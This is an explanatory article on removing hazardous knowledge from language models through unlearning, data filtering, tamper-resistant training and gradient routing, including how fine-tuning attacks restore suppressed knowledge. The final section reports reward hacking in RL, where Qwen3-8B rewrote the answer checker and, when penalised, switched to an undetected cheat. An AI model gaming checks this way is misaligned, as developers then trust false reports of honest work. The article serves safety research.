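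The matched model behaved like the oracle, which had never learned Korean, but when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the matched model learned it much faster. The same happened with a model that had learned multiplication and division as well as addition and subtraction. So even a perfect score on every output doesn't show what knowledge remains in the weights.

The difference came from the starting weights. A randomly initialised model trained to match the same oracle relearned at about the oracle's speed, as the g·u example would suggest. A fresh model with an open gate and an empty store already outputs zero, so training it to match an output of zero does not fill the store.

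Real developers have no oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They used distillation, which trains a fresh model to imitate a teacher's outputs. This passed on the suppression and most of the useful abilities but little of the hidden knowledge, and in some cases the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The student's robustness depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic task, the student of a teacher unlearned with RMU was less robust than the student of one unlearned with a method that makes the model's answers on forget data as uncertain as possible. Before distillation, the RMU teacher's accuracy on addition and subtraction had already fallen to 62%, compared with 80% for the other teacher.

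Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy and β scales the noise. In the g·u example, shrinking the weights with α = 0.6 would reduce the surviving store from 2.83 to 1.13, or 38% of its original value. Larger values of α made unlearning more durable but required more distillation to repair the model.

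At the strongest setting, this matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. That compute is in addition to what the original training run used.

The results were weaker when Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a public model, and tested it on a benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. Relearning slowed, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. A developer that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add an unlearning step before distillation at little extra cost.

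### Leaving the knowledge out

A model that never sees the forbidden text has nothing to suppress. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. It tested them with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark, so the paper dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version that scores each answer separately.

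The filtered models scored near chance on that second version and showed no general loss of ability. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but left the filtered models unchanged.

Filtering used less than 1% of the compute that training did. A keyword list cleared more than 90% of documents, and in some versions a small classifier checked the rest. But the strict version, which dropped everything the keyword list caught, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A developer with a finished model would also have to retrain it to use this method.

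Another, more basic limitation of filtering is that the filtered models answered questions well when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant passage in the prompt. A model that can search the web may therefore not need to remember dangerous information to use it. Circuit breaking, which retrains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, did prevent models from using the supplied passage, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. None of the combinations resisted an attack in which the researchers both fine-tuned the model further and supplied the passage.

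They doubt that filtering works equally well for every kind of unwanted behaviour. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, but a model can be rude, or willing to help with a harmful request, without any special knowledge. In other groups' experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to misuse. This matters for behaviours like reward hacking, which Qwen3-4B discovered through its own attempts without needing to read about it.

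#### What the filter misses

Removing whole documents is also imprecise. GPT-2 learned some French from English web pages that quoted it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the nearby knowledge they wanted to keep. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, removing tokens preserved more biology knowledge than removing documents.

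The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. They also found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, contrary to the worry that a model must understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

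Imperfect labels weakened the filter. A developer could compensate by flagging more text, but this would also remove more harmless material, and the loss can be large. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* project had a precision of 44% when it caught 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

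Developers who use unlearning after training have a similar problem. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model reproducing a song or book in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. Forget sets built by searching the training data for matching words or exact passages often suppressed the work only weakly. The choice of forget set also affected what else the model lost.

Trying to restore filtered knowledge to a biology model can be cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was larger in larger models. But one full fine-tuning run on the excluded data cost only about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think assembling good data would be the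 harder part for an attacker, since their harmless benchmark and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has measured how much a smaller or worse dataset would reduce the danger.

### Training a model to resist later training

Some developers have tried to make a model's weights resist fine-tuning. RepNoise, from 2024, adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text so that later training has less to build on. After Deeb and Roger searched widely over training settings, a RepNoise model recovered as much accuracy as the original model reached with fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues found that RepNoise's protection weakened considerably as relearning went on. The same happened to a method that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the output.

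Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate, and because earlier studies had found that models trained with it resisted fine-tuning poorly and were less fluent.

A newer method, from *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), deliberately uses the vanishing gradient from the g·u example. It relies on gates, found in many networks, whose output and slope are both close to zero when their input is sufficiently negative. In the g·u example, a gate at g = 0 still reopens because its gradient depends on u. If the gate is instead g = max(0, a) and a is well below zero, g is zero and small changes in a don't affect it. Neither a nor u then receives a gradient, so later training can't reopen that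 route.

The method finds the gates by briefly training a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject and noting which ones begin to open. It then pushes those gates shut in the real model while training on the forget and retain sets. Closing a gate blocks only the route through it, and as with any block, new training could build the knowledge somewhere else. The method also relies on an attacker's data opening roughly the same gates as the developer's.

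#### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried a forget term much earlier in training. They removed the most medical fifth of a web dataset, then trained models with up to about a billion parameters on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made some of the removed documents harder to predict. The table compares the largest models with one trained on the unfiltered dataset. The last column shows how many tokens of medical articles each model had to train on before its loss on such articles fell to the unfiltered model's level.

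| Method | Change in general loss | Change in loss on biology questions | Fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made recovery twenty times slower than document filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the model's training data, so a very small amount of fine-tuning undid every method in the table. The advantage was also smaller on medical questions. With longer fine-tuning, the suppressed model matched the token-filtered one.

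O'Brien and colleagues measured something different, so the 300 million tokens that their models withstood don't necessarily contradict these figures. They tested whether the model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted journal articles. Their unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so a fine-tuned model could probably catch up with it partly by learning how journal articles are written. Token counts from different relearning tests are therefore a poor way to rank methods.

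One of their side experiments shows that a model's loss before fine-tuning can be a misleading measure of forgetting. Optimisers usually keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When both shared the same averages in a model with 224 million parameters, medical loss rose by 25.2 instead of 8.1, which looks like much deeper forgetting. Yet undoing it took less fine-tuning, 2.5 times as much as for filtering alone rather than 3.4 times. Almost all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps.

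Classifier errors also do more harm under suppression than under filtering. When a classifier wrongly flags a useful document, filtering only removes it from the training data, while suppression trains the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi used one pretraining run per model and didn't vary the classifier's quality. They also don't know whether their models hold less medical knowledge or only organise it differently. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an unsolved problem.

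### Storing the knowledge where it can be deleted

Gradient routing handles bad labels differently. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, and only that part learns from examples with the forget label. After training, the developer deletes that part.

This can leave less knowledge in the rest of the network than filtering does, even though unlabelled examples still train it. Both parts contribute to the output, so what the deletable part learns reduces how much is left for the rest to learn. Suppose a deletable weight F and a permanent weight R together produce (F + R)·x, the target is x, and both weights start at zero. F learns from every example and R only from those that lack a label. If 10% lack one, R grows a tenth as fast as F, and training stops with R at 0.09. If half lack one, R stops at 0.33. Filtering leaves only the unlabelled examples, which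 would bring R to 1 given enough training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *Gradient Routing*. They trained small models on children's stories and tried to remove the models' knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, both before and after brief retraining. A competing method passed unlabelled stories only through the permanent part of the model, so the removable part could not absorb them. That method helped only when no labels were missing.

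In the first version, the more data the researchers routed, the worse the model became at ordinary stories. With perfect labels, filtering was the most durable method, and routing did no better than RMU once they adjusted for this general damage. In a larger model, they routed 20 words related to virology. After they deleted the part of the model that those words were routed to, repaired the model and retrained it a little, loss was 0.18 higher than before on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Almost all of the difference remained when they left those 20 words out of the measurement, so the deleted part had absorbed more than the words themselves.

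Shilov and colleagues improved the method by blocking updates to the permanent weights directly, whereas the earlier version blocked gradients passing through activations. They first trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

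They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The relearning test measured how many fine-tuning steps it took to restore that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Improved gradient routing | 350 |

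Routing matched the stricter filter but kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It needed about 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Some of its early resistance to relearning may reflect a slightly weaker model. When Shilov and colleagues compared the routed model with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss, the later part of its relearning curve matched the weaker filter's.

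*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once by giving a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could keep the virology module for a trusted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. Filtering would take five training runs to cover five different combinations of subjects, while the modular method took one. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering. The models also resisted relearning about as well as filtered ones, but the test used only about half a million tokens. The researchers expect partial recovery with much more.

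### Routing cheats in reinforcement learning

The same technique can be used on behaviour as well as knowledge, which makes it directly relevant to evasion during training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles in which the model could cheat by changing the code that checked its answer. Their detector caught every case where the model replaced the check with one that always passes, but missed all other cheats.

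With a penalty on flagged answers, the model stopped using that cheat and learned another. In about 26% of its answers, it removed the rule that each number may be used only once. The detector never flagged this, so a developer relying on it could have thought the model was honest. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

With routing, flagged answers kept their full reward, but only the deletable part of the model learned from them. During training, the complete model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of its answers. Once the researchers deleted that part, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. The model's solve rate on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers trained and deleted the same part but ignored the detector, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

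The undetected cheats probably never spread because routing, unlike a penalty or screening, gave them no advantage over detected ones. The deletable part of the model learned the easier, detectable cheat, which satisfied the optimisation pressure from the task. Preventative steering protects a model in a similar way.

This arrangement depends on the detector catching the cheat the model finds most easily. If the easiest cheat went undetected, both parts would learn it from the start. Ward and colleagues also trained the permanent part by itself on separate programming problems that offered no way to cheat, so that it would still work after the other part was deleted. Developers may not have such problems for every task. In six smaller experiments, the researchers used the original task instead and penalised flagged answers from the permanent part, which meant the detector affected the reward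 again.
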